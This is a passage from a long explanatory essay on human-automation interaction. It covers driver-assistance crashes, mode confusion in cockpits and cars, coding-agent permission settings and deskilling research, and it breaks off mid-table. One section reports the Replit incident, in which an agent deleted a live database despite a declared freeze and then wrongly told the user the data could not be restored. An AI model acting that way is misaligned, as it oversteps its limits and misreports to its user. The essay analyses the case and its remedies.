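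Ignoring stationary vehicles above 65 mph is a reasonable engineering trade-off, but it is hard for drivers to recognize that they must respond to those vehicles themselves. Ford knew that they would have to. The owner's manual says that cruise control is not a collision avoidance system, but does not mention that it ignores stationary vehicles above 65 mph. Below that speed, the same feature can slow for a stopped car, so a driver who has watched it do so in slower traffic has good reason to expect the same on the motorway.

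NTSB found that the probable cause in San Antonio was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, which stemmed from overreliance on the automation. It also found that the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda contributed, as did the Honda's position in the lane. In Philadelphia, it found that the driver failed to respond because of alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction that stemmed from overreliance and misuse. Her speed contributed, as did Ford's failure to integrate its speed management properly with BlueCruise. The car had a feature to adjust its speed to the posted limit, but BlueCruise did not require her to use it. Even with that feature on, she could have set the car to exceed the limit by 20 mph.

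Two crashes cannot show how often drivers stop watching the road. One of the drivers was drunk and doing 72 mph through roadworks, which is dangerous in any car. The San Antonio crash is more informative because the driver was apparently sober and knew the system well. People also crash ordinary cars while looking at navigation screens, but he probably would not have looked away for half of the last 30 seconds if he had also had to steer.

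### Whether monitoring the driver can fix this

The crashes show that driver monitoring, the obvious remedy, can fail to detect that a driver isn't watching the road, even though Ford's version was better than many. It combines a camera with steering-wheel sensing, which NTSB regards as an improvement on systems that use only the wheel. IIHS and the magazine *Consumer Reports* had rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other manufacturers' systems.

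Some of these weaknesses can be fixed. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, expects an alert after three seconds of looking away, rather than Ford's five. It also expects one when short glances away add up to ten seconds within half a minute, and only a two-second look at the road resets that count. By the estimate of 14 to 20 seconds, the San Antonio driver would have exceeded this limit. Euro NCAP also tests whether the system detects a phone held at the top of the wheel. But even a perfect eye tracker would miss a driver who is looking at the road and thinking about something else. Making drivers take part in the steering, as in the system that Fuchs and colleagues studied, addresses that problem more directly, but it works only if they keep their hands on the wheel.

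The NTSB recommended that Ford make its monitoring detect repeated short glances away and phones in the driver's line of sight, and time its alerts to minimize time spent looking away. It also recommended that Ford require automatic emergency braking whenever BlueCruise is on, since drivers can currently switch it off, and limit how far the car may exceed the speed limit. It asked NHTSA to require similar driver monitoring in all new cars with Level 2 systems, along with better crash data and automatic notification of the manufacturer after a crash. It asked the Department of Transportation for Level 2 design guidelines, including maximum speeds that reflect what the whole system can handle (BlueCruise's hands-on mode works at up to 113 mph).

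Progress on driver-monitoring standards has been slow. In 2020, NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop the standards together. NTSB has since closed its request to SAE International, noting that it received no response. This weakens Wendling's defence that J3016 could leave driver monitoring to other SAE committees. NHTSA told investigators in July 2025 that it had enough expertise to write standards on its own, and it presented early research results that November. But that year it also dropped a plan to begin work on requiring cars to record more data about Level 2 systems.

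Under a rule NHTSA issued in 2024, most new cars must, from September 2029, be able to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night, and must at least start braking at speeds up to about 90 mph. NTSB calculated that if the car in San Antonio had braked hard from 146 feet away, the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph instead of 74. In one study of rear-end crashes, that difference in speed cut the probability of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%. The rule does not guarantee such a result, because it does not specify how much a car traveling above 62 mph must slow down.

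## How do people lose track of which parts the machine is doing?

A driver can watch the road carefully and still be wrong about which parts of the driving she has to do. If she nudges the wheel, the lane centring may switch off while the car keeps holding its speed, and she may not realise that it has stopped steering. This is mode confusion, a mismatch between what a person believes the system is doing and what it is actually doing.

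A mode is a state of a machine that determines what it does and how it responds to its controls. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) compares cockpit modes to those of a universal remote control. Someone presses the power button to start the DVD player, which would have worked in DVD mode, but turns off the television because the remote is in TV mode. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a textbook chapter, attributes such errors to the user and the machine together, because they require both a user who has lost track of the mode and a device that interprets the same input differently in different modes.

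### How the states multiply

Suppose a car has four features that the driver can switch on and off independently: speed control, lane centring, automatic lane changes, and matching the speed to the posted limit. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible combinations, and in 14 of them some features are on while others are off. Each additional feature doubles the number of combinations, so a fifth would bring it to 32.

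Designers usually rule out some combinations. If automatic lane changes work only with lane centring, and speed-limit matching works only with speed control, each pair has three possible states instead of four, which leaves 3 × 3 = 9 combinations. But the driver can also temporarily override a feature that is switched on. If each of the four features could be off, on or overridden, independently of the others, there would be 3^4 = 81 combinations.

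Mode confusion becomes likely when a system with many states also changes state without a command, and when the display shows the name of a setting without making its effects clear. A large number of states alone does not confuse people. A house with ten light switches has 1,024 possible states, but people aren't confused because each lamp changes only when someone flips its switch, and anyone can see whether it is lit.

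Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe how modes in cockpit automation became harder to track. Early automation changed modes only when the operator told it to, and a single place on the display could show the mode of each function. Later systems also changed modes by themselves, for example when the aircraft reached a target altitude or to keep the pilot from putting it into an unsafe configuration. Designers also spread the mode indications over several displays, each covering one part of the system.

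The same action could also have different effects depending on the state of the aircraft. Before an airliner crashed short of the runway at Bangalore, the pilot had selected a lower altitude. Normally this would only have changed the target altitude. But because the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had entered earlier, the selection also activated OPEN DESCENT, a mode that idled the engines and ignored any altitude limits programmed for the descent. Sarter and Woods think he probably didn't know how close he was to the earlier target, so he had no reason to check for a change of mode. The crew didn't discover the change until ten seconds before impact.

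A person who loses track of an automated system's mode can cause an accident by doing nothing, because the system keeps acting without further input. With a simple device, the same confusion does no harm until the person presses something.

### What pilots knew in the simulator

Sarter and Woods had twenty airline pilots fly a simulated mission containing events that would reveal whether they knew what the automation was doing. During an aborted takeoff, 65% did not realize that the autothrottle was controlling engine thrust, so they did not disconnect it to regain full manual control. Only four pilots managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of them said he was trying to follow standard procedures and did not understand what the automation was doing.

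Some pilots could describe the settings correctly afterwards but had not used this knowledge during takeoff. In another event, air traffic control told the pilots to leave the automatic approach mode at once to avoid a collision. Most knew only one of several ways to do this, and fourteen thought at least one inappropriate method would work, which could have delayed them.

The study shows that trained pilots can lose track of who controls something as basic as engine thrust, mostly when time is short and the situation is unusual. It doesn't show how often this happens on ordinary flights, because it was small and the researchers chose events likely to expose gaps in understanding.

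### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 with 307 people on board struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three passengers died. The National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), found that the pilot flying had unintentionally deactivated automatic airspeed control.

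The pilot flying was an experienced captain but new to the 777, and the captain beside him was on his first flight as an instructor. A third pilot observed from the seat behind them. The weather was clear, but the aircraft was too high, and the pilot flying was trying to descend quickly.

On a 777, the autopilot controls pitch (the angle of the nose) and the autothrottle moves the thrust levers. Either can control the airspeed, because an aircraft speeds up if it gets more thrust or lowers its nose. The mode determines which one does. The table is based on *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014), an article for the Flight Safety Foundation.

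| What the pilot flying did | What the autopilot did | What the autothrottle did | What controlled the airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected a fixed rate of descent | Held that rate | Held the selected speed | The autothrottle |
| Selected "flight level change" to descend faster | Raised the nose to slow the aircraft to the selected speed | Added thrust to climb | The autopilot |
| Disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle | Nothing | Left the levers where he had put them | Nothing, unless a pilot did |

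The second step went wrong because, less than a minute before, the pilot had set the selected altitude to 3,000 feet, the height to which the aircraft would climb if it had to abandon the landing. *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports the investigators' view that he had apparently forgotten this. The mode moves the aircraft towards the selected altitude, which was now above it, so the aircraft began to climb.

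He stopped the climb in the obvious way, by disconnecting the autopilot and pulling back the thrust levers. This put the autothrottle into HOLD mode, in which it stops controlling the airspeed. HOLD appeared in green on the display in front of each pilot, but none of the three noticed. Even a pilot who had seen it could have misread it, since HOLD might easily suggest that something is holding the speed, when it means that the thrust levers stay where they are.

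The autothrottle's speed control also depended on the switches for the flight directors, which display steering guidance. Asiana pilots had an informal practice of turning both flight directors off and then turning one back on. If both had been off at the same time with the autopilot disconnected, the autothrottle would have returned to its speed mode and held 137 knots, the correct approach speed. NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a presentation on the investigation, notes that the two were never off together, and that the 777 manuals did not mention this reset.

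At 500 feet, the airspeed was exactly 137 knots. This looked right, but the speed was falling rapidly because the engines were still at idle. Roger Cox, one of the NTSB's investigators, writes in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that 28 seconds passed between the speed first falling below 137 knots and a pilot advancing the throttles. The instructor took about 17 seconds to detect the low speed, and the pilot flying took at least 24. By the time they tried to abandon the landing, the aircraft could no longer climb away.

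The pilot flying told investigators he had believed the autothrottle was "always working". This was a reasonable inference, because one of its features normally activates the autothrottle when the speed gets too low. But the feature does not work in HOLD. Cox found that many other 777 pilots had not known this either. One company instructor had encountered the exception himself and warned his students about it, including this pilot, but the airline's manuals never included the warning.

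Besides mode confusion, the NTSB blamed the crew's handling of the descent, their poor monitoring of the airspeed, and their delay in abandoning the landing. The pilots were tired, but they had the runway, the approach lights and the speed display in front of them. Cox thought they had ample time to act and found it hard to understand why they did not. Part of the reason is that people check what they believe needs checking. A pilot who thinks the autothrottle is controlling the speed, and who is busy with the descent and the flaps, has less reason to look at the speed display.

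### The same problem in a car

A driver using speed control and lane centring can press the accelerator to get past a lorry. This overrides the speed control, and in many cars the speed control will not brake for the vehicle ahead until she lifts her foot. Lane centring can stay on throughout, so she may take the steering as a sign that everything is working and expect the car to slow down as well.

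A driver may not notice when lane centring drops out and speed control continues. Tesla's Autopilot requires both Traffic Aware Cruise Control and Autosteer to be engaged, according to an NTSB (2021) notice about a crash. If only Traffic Aware Cruise Control is on, the car keeps its speed, which feels much like Autopilot on a straight road, but it will not follow the next bend.

A system can be on while the driver is overriding it, as a crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026 shows. Fortune (2026) reports that the driver told police he had been using the self-driving software. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report, confirms that he had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Tesla classes as Level 2, but also finds that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The Model 3 went straight through a junction where it had to turn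 right and hit a house at more than 70 mph, on a road with a 30 mph limit. A person in the house died.

The driver had switched the system on, and his foot was controlling the speed. The preliminary report does not establish whether any steering or braking assistance was still active, and it gives no grounds for calling the crash mode confusion. According to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026), the driver said he had passed out, and an unconscious driver cannot be mistaken about which mode the car is in. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

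There is better evidence that ordinary drivers misunderstand their systems. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes an online survey of 1,260 regular users of partial automation in cars from Ford, General Motors, Nissan/Infiniti or Tesla. The Ford and Nissan systems keep helping to steer while the driver adjusts the car's position within the lane. IIHS calls this cooperative steering. The General Motors and Tesla systems stop centring the car when the driver steers.

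The owners watched a video of a driver moving gently from one side of a lane to the other, and said what their own system would do. Most thought it would stay on and keep helping, but many General Motors and Tesla owners were wrong. In the Tesla, the driver has to switch the system back on. The General Motors system can resume by itself, but only after the driver has returned to the centre of the lane and stopped steering, and sometimes only after a delay. If the driver lets go of the wheel too soon, the car may briefly go unsteered.

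Owners with cooperative steering were 40% less likely than other owners to say they would keep driving with their hands off the wheel when passing a pickup with a trailer whose wheels touched the lane line. They were 48% less likely to say so when the trailer had been weaving in and out of its lane.

Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that drivers may avoid steering when it means they have to keep reactivating the system. If so, the design affects even drivers who describe it wrongly, perhaps because they have learned that steering is a nuisance without working out why. The survey recorded what people said they would do, and buyers of different makes may differ in other ways. Hands-free driving alone is unlikely to explain the result, because each group included one system that allowed it and one that required hands on the wheel.

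### Permission settings for coding agents

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex let users choose how much the agent may do without asking. The names and details vary and change often, but four kinds of setting are common:

| Setting | What the agent does without asking | What the person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Reads the code and proposes changes | Decides whether the plan should go ahead |
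| Ask-first | Reads the code, then waits before an edit or a command | Approves or rejects each action |
| Auto-accept | Edits files, but may still ask before running other commands | Approves those commands and checks the edits afterwards |
| Unrestricted | Edits files and runs commands | Notices if something goes wrong and stops the agent |

These settings are modes, because the same request has different effects in each. If the developer at the online shop types "fix the expiry time of the discount codes", the agent proposes a change in the planning setting but may change the program in the unrestricted one. If she wrongly believes that the agent will ask first, she may go to lunch and come back to edits in thirty files. If she wrongly believes that it won't ask, she comes back to find it still waiting for an answer to its first question, and loses only time.

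Settings can also change as a side effect of something else the user does. Approving a plan may end the planning setting and let the agent start editing. Choosing "don't ask again" for one command can leave a permission in place long after the user has forgotten it. The user made these choices herself, so the changes are less hidden than on the 777, but she may have been thinking about the plan or the command, not the setting, when she clicked.

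The name of a setting also leaves out what the agent can reach. "Auto-accept" is fairly harmless on a copy of the shop's code, because the team can discard the copy, but much riskier on a computer that holds the password to the live database. Some tools therefore have separate settings for when the agent must ask and what it is technically able to do. This is safer, but the user has to keep track of two modes.

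### A freeze that was only an instruction

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, which provides online programming tools. By his public account, he had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything, but it deleted the contents of the application's live database anyway. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it by rolling the database back.

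Lemkin believed that a freeze was in force. He had typed the instruction and the agent had received it, but nothing in the system prevented the agent from changing the database. If he thought the instruction had put the system into a protected state, he was mistaken about its mode. Some pilots in the simulator study made a similar mistake when they entered a new target for the flight path without activating a mode to reach it. Sarter and Woods compare this to speaking to a colleague, who would have understood that the pilot wanted the aircraft to go there.

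But the agent also failed to follow an instruction, which is a different problem. The 777's autothrottle did what Boeing had designed it to do in HOLD, and a pilot who understood the mode could have predicted this. Lemkin could have understood that his freeze was only an instruction and still have lost the data. A clearer display helps a person who is wrong about the mode, but it does not make an agent follow instructions. After the incident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced both kinds of remedy. The company would separate development databases from live ones, and it was working on a setting in which the agent could only plan and discuss.

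### What each remedy costs

The simplest remedy is to have fewer modes. A car with a single switch for both speed control and steering has two states instead of four. But removing modes also removes the flexibility they were added to provide. Boeing, for example, created HOLD so that a pilot could adjust the thrust briefly without disconnecting the autothrottle. Sarter and Woods point out in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* that every added option is one more thing for the user to know about and track. Some people replace their universal remote with three separate ones and put up with the clutter.

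Designers can instead make mode changes more noticeable by adding a sound or vibration to the on-screen text. Crews can also announce changes aloud. Asiana's procedures required this, but the pilot flying did not call out "flight level change", and his colleague was probably busy with the flaps. Announcements demand attention when people have the least to spare, and users learn to ignore a system that announces every change. A message about the consequence, such as "speed not controlled", would probably have helped more than the word HOLD. In *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation, to develop requirements for warnings of low speed and height suited to the phase of flight. The 777 already had a low-speed warning, but Boeing had designed it for cruising, and it came too late for a landing.

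The board also asked for better training on the autothrottle. Training is worthwhile but may not be enough, because some pilots in the simulator study knew the settings and still failed to apply that knowledge when they needed it.

Another possibility is to switch off every subfunction whenever the person takes over one of them, so that they never have to work out which ones are still on. This might have helped on flight 214, because low-speed protection was unavailable in HOLD but would have been available with the autothrottle off. Cox said in Business Insurance's *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash* that with this protection the thrust would probably have increased 20 seconds before impact.

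In cars, however, the IIHS survey shows a drawback to switching everything off. Drivers may hesitate to make a small correction at the wheel if it ends all the assistance. A driver who brakes lightly for a merging car would also lose steering assistance at an awkward moment. A reasonable compromise is to keep everything on during small adjustments and switch everything off, with a clear signal, when the driver takes over. The designer then has to decide what counts as a small adjustment, and drivers have to learn that limit.

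For agents, the most reliable remedy is to enforce limits through permissions. If Lemkin's agent had had read-only access to the live database, it could not have deleted anything there. Permissions hold even if the user forgets the setting or the agent ignores instructions. They do not make the agent's other work correct, and they protect only what somebody thought to restrict.

Permissions take time to set up and block some legitimate work. When the shop needs to change the live database, someone has to make the change by hand or give the agent temporary access. Teams that find this tedious may grant broad access and leave it in place. Having the agent ask for approval before each risky action avoids permanent access, but it works only if the person reads the requests.

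Hard limits are more difficult to justify when they restrict the person. A car that blocked full acceleration on a 30 mph street might have prevented the crash in Katy, but a driver may occasionally need to accelerate hard to get out of danger. Boeing defended HOLD on similar grounds, saying its design keeps pilots ultimately in charge of the aircraft. Taking away an agent's access to a live database doesn't have this problem, because the team can still change the database.

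## What is left for people when the machine takes the easy steps?

Restricting an agent's permissions protects the live database, but the team still has to decide what work the developer should keep. Many teams never do. They automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, an approach known as the leftover principle. The online shop would then give the agent every step it can manage this month. If next month's version can also deploy, the shop would hand over deployment too, without anyone asking whether the developer's remaining steps still make a workable job.

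Under Fitts's list, each function goes to whoever performs it better, which takes more account of people. But the list assigns functions one at a time. A designer can instead plan the human and machine shares together, asking what people need to do their part and where they will get it. This may mean leaving people some work that the machine does better. If the agent writes better tests than the developer, Fitts's list assigns it all the tests. A team planning both shares together might still have her write a few, because writing them is how she learns what the code is supposed to do.

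The classic case against the leftover principle is *Ironies of Automation* by Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied industrial plants. The paper argues that automating the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge writes that designers may see the human operator as unreliable and try to eliminate him, but they still leave him the tasks they cannot think how to automate. He ends up with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and little support for doing them.

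In a plant that normally runs itself, two jobs remain. The operator monitors the automation, and when it fails he takes over or calls someone more experienced. Taking over requires three things that operators used to get from running the plant by hand:

- **Skill at the controls.** An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. An expert who has spent a long time only monitoring may perform like a beginner. When a reading looks wrong, he also can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he misjudged his last action.
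- **General knowledge of the plant.** He needs this to work out a response to a fault that no procedure covers. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and Bainbridge thinks they acquire this kind only by using it and seeing what happens.
- **Knowledge of its current state.** An operator running a plant by hand remembers his predictions and decisions more than the raw readings. This picture takes time to build, so operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no such time.

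Operators also usually take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than on an ordinary day but have had less practice.

If a computer weighs more factors than a person can and decides faster, even an alert operator cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. For example, a controller might keep opening a valve to make up for a leak, and the operator would see nothing unusual until the valve was fully open. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

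Part of this argument is purely logical, since if designers automate whatever machines can do, nothing guarantees that the remaining work suits a person. The rest relies on empirical claims that skills fade without use, that this kind of knowledge comes from practice, and that people need time to form a picture of the current situation. Bainbridge cites studies showing that experienced and inexperienced operators perform differently, but none for her claim that monitoring turns experienced operators into inexperienced ones. To illustrate how knowledge fades, she asks readers to think of a school subject they have not considered since the exam. These claims are plausible, but how much skill people lose, and how fast, has to be measured.

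### Endoscopists working without their AI

Medicine allows a direct test, because doctors who use AI for some procedures still do others without it. In a colonoscopy, the doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. An AI detection system marks suspicious spots on the screen. The doctor still steers the instrument and watches the same picture, so the system takes over only part of the search.

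*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced an AI system with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). If the AI caused this drop, the doctors were missing adenomas they would previously have caught in about one patient in seventeen.

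But the study was not randomised and had no comparison group. The season may have contributed to the drop, or the patients may have differed, particularly if doctors chose which colonoscopies to do with AI. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded.

A larger Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which Norway's registry uses as a stand-in for adenomas.

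| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount with AI. Pedersen and colleagues had expected this improvement to last, but after the AI was gone, these doctors' results were not reliably better or worse than at the start. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a change in the odds of finding a polyp between a 24% fall and a 12% rise. The Polish study had estimated a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma.

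Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on the system, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. The less experienced group's results are harder to interpret because its members gained nearly two years of ordinary practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

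Some evidence suggests that AI can help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), trainees who had learned with AI detection did better on later quality measures than those trained conventionally. The comparison involved only six endoscopists, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference.

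### Programmers learning a new library

The endoscopists already had the skill, but a junior developer who works with AI from her first day may never acquire the equivalent skill in programming. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* by randomly assigning 52 programmers to work with or without an AI assistant. None of the programmers had used Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks and then took a quiz without AI. The assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could write complete solutions to both tasks if asked.

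The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to The Next Web's *Never-skilling*. The AI group was not significantly faster, although all of its members finished both tasks and four people in the other group did not. The largest gap was on debugging questions, though the researchers had not planned to break down the results by question type. The median participant met three errors while working without AI and one with it, and Shen and Tamkin think that resolving those errors taught people how the library worked. This fits Bainbridge's view that knowledge comes from use and feedback.

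They also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted 24 members of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
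| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who asked only about concepts did about as well as those without AI. But participants chose their own approach, and the groups were tiny. More curious programmers may both ask better questions and learn more, so the table doesn't show that adopting the approach in the last row would raise anyone's score.

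The experiment lasted about an hour and covered a single library that participants did not need to master for their jobs. It shows that people learned less with AI, not that they lost knowledge they already had. The AI group scored lower at every level of experience, so the problem was not limited to beginners. Anthropic, where the study was done, describes the participants as mostly junior, but over half reported at least seven years of coding experience.

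Studies differ on whether using AI harms learning. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) cites a study of 69 learners aged 10 to 17 in which access to a code generator did not harm learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that controlled experiments repeatedly find that AI improves immediate performance while later unaided ability stays flat or falls, and that the outcome depends heavily on how people use it. The paper does not claim this proves that AI is eroding learning at scale.

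### Knowing the code in front of you

A skilled programmer can still get lost in code she did not write. She lacks knowledge of the current state, which is Bainbridge's third requirement, and people can lose that knowledge without months of disuse.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards, the students answered questions about their code while seeing only some extracts from it.

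The agent users had built more accurate games in less time, but they scored much lower on the questions. They were worse at recognising which functions their code contained and at saying what a given piece was for. There was no clear difference on questions about what would happen if part of the code changed. Balepur and colleagues suggest that those questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the site behaved without understanding the code.

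The students then had 20 minutes to add a new winning rule, colours and a reset button without the agent. The two groups did about equally well. A further analysis suggests that agent users started from better code but understood it less, and that these effects cancelled out. So the study supports Bainbridge more clearly on the loss of knowledge than on its consequences.

Reviewing the agent's edits may help somewhat. Students who accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for those who let changes through automatically, but the first group already knew more about web programming. Even this group scored below the chatbot group's average. Few of the students expected that they would have to extend their code later, so they had less reason to study it than a professional who will maintain a program for years.

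### Is the remaining work harder?

If AI removes the easy work, the remaining work should be harder on average, and perhaps more tiring. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), the survey that comes closest to testing this, had developers rate 26 aspects of their work with and without AI. With AI, they reported less deep focus, less control over design, more switching between tasks, and losing track more often of what their code was supposed to do.

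However, they reported practically no change in how much they found and fixed bugs or solved hard problems on their own. This does not fit the idea that hard tasks simply take the place of the easy ones. The strain seems to come more from fragmented attention and a weaker grasp of the code. These are self-reports, though, and the survey did not measure how difficult each remaining problem was.

The developers also stepped through code with a debugger much less, even though they fixed about as many bugs. They may be asking the AI to find the cause of the bugs. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 84.7% of the practitioners surveyed used AI for debugging, nearly as many as the 86.9% who used it to generate code. People who assume that debugging will remain the developers' job may therefore be wrong.

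### Drudgery, obsolete skills and scheduled practice

Defenders of automation can reply that easy work is often tedious. A developer who has to make the same change in forty files may miss one because she is bored, and she learns little from the repetition. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) cites research by Khemka and Houck in which developers most wanted AI to take over repetitive work such as generating tests and writing documentation. Fewer wanted it to write new code, a task that gave them a sense of accomplishment.

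Bainbridge reports a study in which pilots dealing with an emergency in the aircraft planned more when the autopilot was flying, apparently because it freed them to think. In abnormal weather they planned less with the autopilot on, presumably because it was handling the conditions for them. Relief from routine work therefore helps when people turn to a problem that still needs them. But a task can be both tedious and instructive. Writing tests is one of the tasks developers most want to hand over, and it also forces them to decide what the code should do in each case.

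Another reply is that losing a skill is harmful only if someone will need it again, and some skills are no longer worth keeping. Shen and Tamkin expect that remembering the exact syntax of functions will matter less than designing systems. People also learn from AI. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, 64.2% of respondents reported significant learning benefits, and the same share named skill degradation as a challenge.

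How often that happens depends partly on what has to be done when something fails. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, because then nobody has to take over in a hurry. An aircraft in flight can't stop, but the online shop can roll back a bad change within minutes, so losing quick reactions matters much less in software than in a cockpit. Someone still has to find out why the change failed before the team tries again, unless an agent can do that reliably. Uwe Friedrichsen, a software consultant, thinks it unlikely that systems based on language models will ever be free of errors. In *AI and the ironies of automation*, he suggests that specialist "AI fixers" may emerge, who keep their skills by doing by hand the work that others delegate. This is a guess, but such a job would give some people a reason to stay in practice.

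The most practical reply is to schedule practice for everyone. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator if that is impossible. A crude simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommends teaching people general problem-solving strategies.

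Airlines use both methods. Pilots return to the simulator regularly and can also fly parts of ordinary flights by hand when conditions are good. It is hard to tell how much this helps, because serious failures are rare and airlines change their training, equipment and procedures at the same time. More hand flying might have helped the pilot of Asiana flight 214 notice the falling airspeed sooner, but it would not have taught him that the autothrottle stops controlling speed in HOLD mode.

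### When the agent drafts and the developer debugs

Suppose the shop's agent now writes all the code, and the developer keeps the design decisions and the debugging. At first this should work well, because she has written code for ten years and has a good idea of where to look when something breaks.

Discount codes start expiring a day early for some customers. If she had written the change, she might remember converting the expiry time to the customer's time zone in two places. Instead, she has to read the agent's code to learn how it handles time zones before she can look for the mistake. Debugging is harder than it used to be, even though her skills are intact. Balepur and colleagues' results also suggest weaker understanding, but in their study the better starting code made up for it, which could happen at the shop too.

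A developer who leaves the easy steps to an agent may make worse design decisions later, because much of what she knows about which designs cause trouble comes from having had to work with them. If she has struggled with time zones in three earlier projects, she would probably insist on doing the conversion in a single place. A junior colleague who has always had an agent may approve a design without seeing why it matters. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a commentary on Bainbridge's paper, identifies the same problem in systems that were automated from the start, since Bainbridge's argument assumes that people once did the work themselves.

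Better agents would reduce the number of such nights, but they would also give both developers less practice, so the remaining failures could take longer to fix. Whether the shop benefits overall depends on how quickly failures become rarer compared with how much harder each one becomes to fix. Neither the programming experiments, which lasted at most a few hours, nor the surveys can show which effect is larger.

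*Ironies of Agentic AI*, an essay on Bainbridge's relevance to AI agents, recommends training, simulation and periodic manual operation. At the shop, each developer could write one change a week by hand, or track down bugs that a colleague had planted in a copy of the code. This would maintain their general skill, but it would not teach them what the agent had done in its own changes, such as how it had handled time zones.

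For that, the developer needs to take some part in the change. She could write the tests for a customer who is travelling, or sketch how the conversion should work before the agent starts, and leave the agent to update the forty files that use the result. She could also question the agent about its code before accepting it. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, 19 of 20 interviewees said they built up their understanding before delegating unfamiliar work, though one of them had used AI to build a project where he could check the behaviour but not the code. This involvement uses up some of the time the agent saves, and a manager who counts only finished changes will notice the lost time long before the benefit.

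## Does the split between steering and speed have a counterpart in software work?

When a developer writes the tests and an agent writes the code, they split the software task much as a driver and a Level 1 feature split driving, with each doing one activity throughout. The comparison helps only if the parts are separable in both cases, and steering and speed are less separable than they appear in J3016's list of subtasks.

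### How speed changes the steering

A car in a bend accelerates sideways at v²/R, where v is its speed and R is the radius of the bend. The tyres have to supply this acceleration and any braking from the same grip. *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (2018) gives the limit for a single tyre: the combined force cannot exceed the friction coefficient, μ, times the load on the tyre. For the whole car, this is roughly

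a_x² + a_y² ≤ (μg)²

where a_x is the braking, a_y is the sideways acceleration, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s².

Suppose the bend has a radius of 300 metres and the road is slippery, with a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.4, about half the value for dry asphalt.

| Speed | Sideways acceleration the bend needs | Braking left | Shortest stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
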